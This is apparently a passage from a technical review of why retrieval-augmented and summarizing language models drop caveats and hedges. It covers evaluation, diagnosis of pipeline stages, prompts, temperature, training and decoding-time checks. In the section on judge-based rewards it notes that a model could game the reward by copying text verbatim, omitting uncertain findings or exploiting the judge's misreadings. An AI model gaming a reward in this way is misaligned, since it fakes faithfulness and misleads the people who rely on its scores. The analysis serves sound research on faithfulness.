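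On average, the method matched human ratings more closely than six other ways of using a model judge. Its accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful texts, was 81.6 percent for RAG answers in four languages, against 78.1 percent for the next best method. For news summaries in eight languages, the figures were 74.9 and 72.0 percent. Scoring each group of questions in a separate request, instead of all 30 at once, added one or two points.

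These figures are for faithfulness as a whole, so they don't show how well the certainty questions work. Of those six, only the question about probabilities would clearly catch an added hedge. Averaging can also hide errors. If 10 means no error and a summary scores 10 on five questions but 1 for a missing exception, the group average is still 8.5, so the individual answers are more useful for finding lost qualifiers. Sheth and colleagues also mix questions where "yes" is good with ones where "yes" is bad, so anyone who reuses the list should first make all the scores run in the same direction.

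### Validating a score when people disagree

Raters often disagree about how certain a statement is, so one person's opinion is a poor standard for testing an automatic score. Deliberate rewordings, like those Belem and colleagues used, provide a firmer test, as long as some of them leave certainty unchanged. Those unchanged cases give the false-alarm rate, which is needed to interpret the detection rate.

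For natural text, the standard should be the average rating of several people. If a judge comes closer to that average than a typical rater does, it can estimate how a typical reader would see the change, but it can't settle close cases.

The final test should use new documents. Fox and colleagues used software to revise the prompt that checked each fact. The chosen version scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new ones.

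### Finding the stage that loses the caveat

A low score on the final answer doesn't show which part of a RAG system to repair. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates three failures: the search doesn't find the right source, the evidence doesn't fit into the final prompt, or the model has the evidence and still answers wrongly. For caveats, it also helps to check the index, because the indexing software may have skipped a footnote or cut an exception in half.

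Suppose a developer writes 100 questions, each about a claim with a known caveat, and measures three rates:

- The whole caveat is in the index for 90 percent of the questions.
- When it is in the index, it reaches the prompt together with its claim 60 percent of the time.
- When both reach the prompt, the answer keeps the caveat 50 percent of the time.

chance that the answer has the caveat = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27

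Out of 100 caveats, 90 are in the index, 54 reach the model and 27 reach the reader.

| Stage | Caveats lost | In the answer if this stage alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 10 | 30 |
| Retrieval | 36 | 45 |
| Writing | 27 | 54 |

Retrieval loses the most caveats, but perfecting the writing stage would preserve more of them than perfecting retrieval would, because the model would still drop half of the caveats recovered by a better search when it wrote its answer.

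The developer can test these predictions by supplying the caveat by hand. Adding every missing caveat to the index should raise the result from 27 to 30. Putting every caveat in the prompt beside its claim bypasses both the index and the search, and should raise the result to 50. Adding the caveat to the finished answer gives 100 by definition, so this is worth doing only to test a later step in which another model summarizes the answer.

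The real result may differ from the prediction. Suppose only 42 answers keep the caveat when it is always in the prompt. The model kept 27 of the 54 caveats the search found on its own, so it must have kept only 15 of the other 46, or about a third. This would suggest that the caveats the search misses are also harder for the model to use, perhaps because they never name the claim they limit.

Giving a model the right passage directly can expose large failures at the writing stage. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave small models the passage that contained the answer and categorized 2,588 of their wrong responses. Most had no meaningful overlap with the passage. The same test can be used on larger models, which should do better.

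The rates can also affect each other. *A Systems-Level Analysis* found that retrieving more text made the evidence more likely to reach the prompt, but answers were best with a moderate amount. If a longer list of chunks raised the retrieval rate in the example from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowered the writing rate from 0.5 to 0.35, the final figure would fall from 27 to about 25 percent. A developer who adds a caveat by hand should therefore remove an equal amount of irrelevant text to keep the prompt the same length.

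Small samples make the later rates uncertain. With 27 successes out of 54, the true writing rate could plausibly be between about 37 and 63 percent, so 100 questions may not be enough to choose between two repairs.

If an agent searches several times, developers need a log of every search and its results, because the agent may lose a caveat in one step and find it again in another. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes a way to test whether a diagnosis based on such a log is correct. The researchers create a failure at a known step, for example by deleting the retrieved evidence, let the agent continue, and check whether the diagnosis identifies that step. A developer could adapt this test by deleting only the caveat.

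## Prompts, training and checks that preserve qualifiers

If tests show that a model drops qualifiers while writing, a developer can change its prompt, train it differently or check its drafts. These remedies can preserve only qualifiers that reach the model, so they don't replace better chunking and search, or a separate list of restrictions in long agent sessions. Changing the prompt is the cheapest remedy and has the most direct evidence.

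### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee compared three prompts. The first asked only for a summary. The second also told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved answers in earlier research. The third included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions themselves. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

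| Model | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall. The accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a generalized conclusion by 1.90 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Across the six models in the table, the share of generalized conclusions rose from 52.5 to 64 percent.

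DeepSeek accounts for 41 of the 71 additional generalized summaries, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalized less often with the accuracy prompt than with the simple one. The average doesn't predict how asking for accuracy will affect a particular model, so a developer can't assume that it will help.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but haven't tested, an analogy with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. A simpler problem is that the instruction doesn't define "inaccuracy", so a model could treat "treated patients improve" as an accurate account of a trial in which treated patients improved. This would explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made most models worse.

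### Asking for the same certainty

Belem and colleagues gave a more specific instruction by adding three sentences, one after another, to their prompts for scientific findings: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the average share of findings whose certainty changed fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent in paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent in news versions.

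The prompt's third sentence reduced certainty inflation the most. The first two sentences lowered the share of strengthened findings in paraphrases only from 26.7 to 24.6 percent, and adding the third lowered it to 19.4 percent. The full prompt reduced the share of weakened findings by less, from 23.9 to 20.7 percent. The two errors were then about equally common, but the paraphrases still strengthened or weakened many findings.

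Some of the remaining 40 percent is probably noise, because the judge sometimes reports a difference between equally certain texts. The paraphrasing prompt also still barred models from copying phrases from the source, including hedges. The news prompt had no such rule, and its distortion rate fell about twice as far, although it also started higher. Prompts meant to preserve hedges should allow models to copy them.

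Du and colleagues told models not to "convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements". The table shows the percentages before and after they added this and other instructions to the basic prompts. The last two columns cover only the diagnoses the model kept.

| Model and task | Diagnoses kept | Same certainty | Made definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient | 33 → 37 | 34 → 43 | 45 → 40 |
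| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient | 47 → 48 | 39 → 46 | 43 → 37 |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient | 48 → 51 | 38 → 48 | 43 → 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, handoff | 55 → 68 | 43 → 63 | 42 → 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, handoff | 50 → 62 | 46 → 63 | 38 → 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b, handoff | 53 → 59 | 44 → 56 | 38 → 29 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all the source's marked diagnoses that reached the reader with their original certainty. For Claude's handoff summaries, that share rose from 24 to 42 percent.

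Du and colleagues didn't test the instruction about hedges by itself, so it may not be the only reason more hedges survived. The longer prompt also told models to use only information from the source, add no interpretations, and preserve the original level of detail as closely as possible. The models kept more diagnoses too, which suggests that their summaries followed the source more closely in general, and this may have helped preserve the hedges.

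The longer prompt didn't make models noticeably more cautious, and they still rarely made a diagnosis less certain. But the study only counted diagnoses that already had a hedge or negation in the source, so it would have missed a model adding "possibly" to a plain diagnosis of pneumonia.

### What a prompt should specify

The accuracy prompt gives a general goal, while the two more successful prompts name the feature to preserve. This difference probably matters, but the studies don't isolate its effect. "Do not hallucinate" is about as vague as the accuracy instruction, and it didn't increase certainty inflation. Peters and Chin-Yee also measured scope rather than certainty, so their result doesn't show how their prompt affected hedges.

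The specific instruction from Belem and colleagues covers changes in certainty in both directions, while the one from Du and colleagues forbids only changes from uncertain to definite. Neither mentions patient groups, time limits, exceptions or attribution. A prompt for trial reports could ask the model to keep all of these with each claim, make no claim more or less certain, and copy the original wording where a paraphrase might change the meaning. None of these studies tested such a prompt.

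Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers automatically add an instruction to report results in the past tense. They didn't test this. In the later study of how people interpret generics, lay readers thought past-tense findings applied almost as widely as present-tense ones.

### The conflict over temperature

At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses its most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower at zero than at 0.7, and they recommend zero for important summaries. But Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion was 9 to 20 percent higher at zero than at 1, depending on the model, and that most of the additional changes made findings sound more certain.

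A small example shows how zero could have either effect. Suppose that after the word "Nelotrine", a model gives "lowers" a probability of 60 percent and "may" 40 percent. Temperature *T* changes each probability *p* as follows:

new probability = *p*^(1/*T*) / (sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all the possible words)

The model would write "may" 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 36 percent at 0.7, and never at zero. If the rate at 1 were 60 percent, the model would always write "may" at zero. A temperature of zero makes the model choose its most likely wording every time, which helps only if that wording is faithful to the source. The example also suggests that the difference between 0.7 and 1 is too small to explain why the studies disagree.

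The way they counted errors may explain more. Peters and Chin-Yee classed a whole summary as generalized if any of its claims about results was generalized. Imagine a summary with five such claims, where the model prefers the past tense but has a 10 percent chance of slipping into the present each time:

chance of at least one slip = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

At temperature zero, the slips would disappear and the summary would count as restricted. Belem and colleagues scored single sentences for certainty, and a model's most likely wording for a sentence may often be firmer than the source's. Both results could then be correct, but neither study tested this explanation.

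The models differ too. Only 400 of the 4,300 abstract summaries in the 2025 study were generated at a temperature of zero. All 400 came from models the researchers reached through an API, so none came from ChatGPT-4o or DeepSeek. Belem and colleagues tested mostly newer models on shorter texts.

Other evidence gives little reason to rely on temperature. Du and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, and the models still often dropped hedges. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries were more faithful at temperatures of both 0.3 and 0.7, though the study didn't count qualifiers. A developer should test several settings on the documents the system will handle, and score scope and certainty separately.

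### Training on examples and preferences

A prompt has to counteract habits the model learned in training. Belem et al. and Du et al. both propose training methods that could change those habits, but neither group trained a model.

The simplest method is supervised training on source texts paired with rewrites that keep every qualifier. Du and colleagues suggest using their clinical collection, which marks the hedges in each document but doesn't include faithful rewrites. Developers would have to produce those and correct the errors in the collection's labels. Published abstracts are a convenient alternative, but many contain spin.

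Preference training would use pairs of summaries that differ only in a qualifier. The preferred version has to depend on the source:

| Source | Preferred summary | Rejected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nelotrine may lower stroke risk. | Nelotrine may lower stroke risk. | Nelotrine lowers stroke risk. |
| Nelotrine lowers stroke risk. | Nelotrine lowers stroke risk. | Nelotrine may lower stroke risk. |
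| Nelotrine lowers stroke risk in adults over 65. | Nelotrine lowers stroke risk in adults over 65. | Nelotrine lowers stroke risk in adults. |

If trained on only the first kind of pair, the model could learn to write "may" everywhere. The second kind trains it not to add hedges to firm claims. Real pairs should also include paraphrases, or the model may learn only to copy.

Such pairs are fairly easy to make. To test their judge, Belem and colleagues had models raise or lower the certainty of findings, and the typical edit changed only two to four words. Developers could make training pairs the same way.

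### Rewards from a certainty judge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own summaries and receives a score for each. Belem and colleagues suggest penalizing changes in certainty. Their judge's verdict, *d*, runs from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain), so a simple reward could be:

reward = 1 − |*d*| / 2

A claim would earn 1 if its strength were unchanged, 0.5 if it became slightly stronger or weaker, and 0 if it became clearly stronger or weaker. Penalizing only overstatement would encourage the model to hedge everything.

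A model could still earn full marks under this balanced version by copying the source word for word, or by omitting every uncertain finding so that the judge had nothing to compare. It could also learn wordings that the judge misreads. The reward would therefore need separate terms for readability and for omitted important claims, and people or a different judge should do the final evaluation.

*PrefixNLI* (2025) describes earlier work in which Roit and colleagues encouraged faithfulness in general by rewarding summaries that an entailment checker accepted. This reward wouldn't discourage added hedges or missing caveats, because entailment checkers accept both.

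### Training a model to express its own uncertainty

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* has a different aim from these methods. It trains a model to hedge according to how consistent its own answers are. The researchers built the training data from ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions. They added wording to match each answer's estimated confidence, such as "possible" for 40 to 55 percent and "certain" for above 90 percent.

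They scored how well hedges matched the model's consistency on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The score for the largest model, OLMo 2 13B, rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the set of questions and the style of hedge. Creating the training data took 15 hours and training a model about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

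The same method could make a summarizer worse. Suppose a source says that nelotrine "may lower" the risk of stroke, and a model writes "lowers" in all ten drafts. The method would label the claim "certain" because the drafts agree. To train a summarizer, developers would have to take the level of certainty from the source instead. The rest of the procedure might still be useful, but the study covered only question answering.

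### Checking each word during writing

Software can also steer a model while it writes. In *PrefixNLI*, the generating model proposes likely next words, and a small entailment model checks each one. The checker estimates the probability, *p*, that the text so far, including the new word, could still become a statement the source supports. If *p* is below 0.5, the software lowers that word's score:

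new score = old score + *λ* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

*λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With *λ* at 1 and *p* at 0.2, the word's relative probability falls to a quarter. A word that started at 60 percent would then rank below one that started at 30 percent. In the paper's illustration, the generator gives "Jeremy" a higher probability than "Nicky", the name the article supports, and the penalty changes the output to "Nicky".

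The researchers tested the method on two collections of news articles. The table gives the results for Llama models of three sizes on the harder collection. Faithfulness is the average percentage of sentences in a summary that a separate, larger checker accepted.

| Generator | Faithfulness alone | With checking | Seconds alone | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7 | 74.8 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
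| 3 billion | 76.2 | 82.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 8 billion | 81.5 | 87.0 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Across both collections, checking made writing 1.4 to 2.9 times slower. An older method, which completed the whole summary before judging each possible next word, took 114 seconds with the smallest model and improved faithfulness less. The new method needs the generator's word scores, so developers can't use it with commercial models that don't provide them.

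The study didn't measure qualifiers separately, so its results might not carry over to them. If the source attributes the claim to one small trial, "Nelotrine lowers the risk of stroke" could still become faithful if the sentence continued with "according to one small trial". The checker should therefore accept these words. It could then penalize a full stop placed right after them, which might lead the generator to add the missing attribution. But if the summary omits the twelve-week follow-up, there is no particular wrong word to penalize.

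The checker also makes mistakes. Its F1 score for detecting unsupported text was 78.1 on one test and only 47.6 on another.

### Editing a finished draft

Post-editing starts after the model has written a full summary. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025) used one model as both critic and editor. The critic scored a news summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. If the score was below 5, the editor located an unsupported passage and rewrote the summary. This repeated for up to five rounds, and most summaries scored 5 within four.

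On one collection, editing by Llama 3.3 70B raised a question-and-answer faithfulness score from 2.43 to 3.64, but a second automatic score barely changed, from 0.795 to 0.803. The reported editing success rate of 98.6 percent is misleadingly high because it counts unfaithful summaries that the editor changed, whether or not the change was correct.

The two automatic scores disagreed on a second collection, which is a reason to treat them with caution. Llama's edits did better than human edits on the first score (2.67 to 2.55) but worse on the second (0.856 to 0.905).

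One version of the editor also named the type of error. Its categories included wrong people, actions, times and places, and information not found in the article, but not changes in certainty or lost exceptions. Developers could add those, but the critic would still have to notice the errors. Since model judges often miss omissions, it would be safer to check the draft against a list of the source's qualifiers and tell the editor which ones are missing.

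Five rounds require at least ten calls to a model, and unnecessary edits could change the hedges in a faithful summary. When Lee and colleagues compared Llama's critic with human judgments, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was about 75 percent, so it would send some faithful summaries for editing. An editor should replace only the faulty words.

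Liu and colleagues found that human summaries were still more faithful than model summaries when the models were prompted to correct themselves.

### Choosing among several drafts

In reranking, a model writes several drafts and a verifier picks the most faithful. Belem and colleagues suggest this for preserving certainty but didn't test it. If each draft of a sentence had a 40 percent chance of distorting its certainty, and the drafts were independent, then:

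chance that all four drafts are distorted = 0.4⁴ = 0.026

The real improvement would be smaller, because drafts from the same model tend to share mistakes and the verifier may choose the wrong draft. The temperature also has to be above zero, because otherwise the drafts would be nearly identical.

Four drafts would take four calls to the writing model, and comparing each draft with the source in both orders, as Belem and colleagues did, would add eight calls to the judge. The verifier would also have to check for missing caveats and added hedges. If it checked only entailment, it could favour the draft with the least information.

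### Quoting the limiting words

A summary can also quote the source's limiting words beside the claim:

> According to the report, nelotrine may lower the risk of stroke in adults over 65 with atrial fibrillation, "except in those with severe kidney disease".

A simple text search can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, and it uses less compute and is more reliable than a model judge. A match proves that the quotation is real, but the model may have quoted the wrong caveat or missed a more important one.

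None of these studies tested this kind of summary. The nearest evidence is Du and colleagues' classification test, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to quote the words expressing a diagnosis's certainty. They don't report how often the quotations themselves were correct, and finding a caveat in a 30-page policy is harder than finding a hedge in a short extract.

Quoting keeps the author's exact degree of certainty. But it makes summaries longer, and readers may skip quotations if every sentence has one. Ordinary hedges can stay in the claim without being quoted. Quotations are most useful for exceptions, doses and safety limits, where a small change in wording could affect what the reader does.
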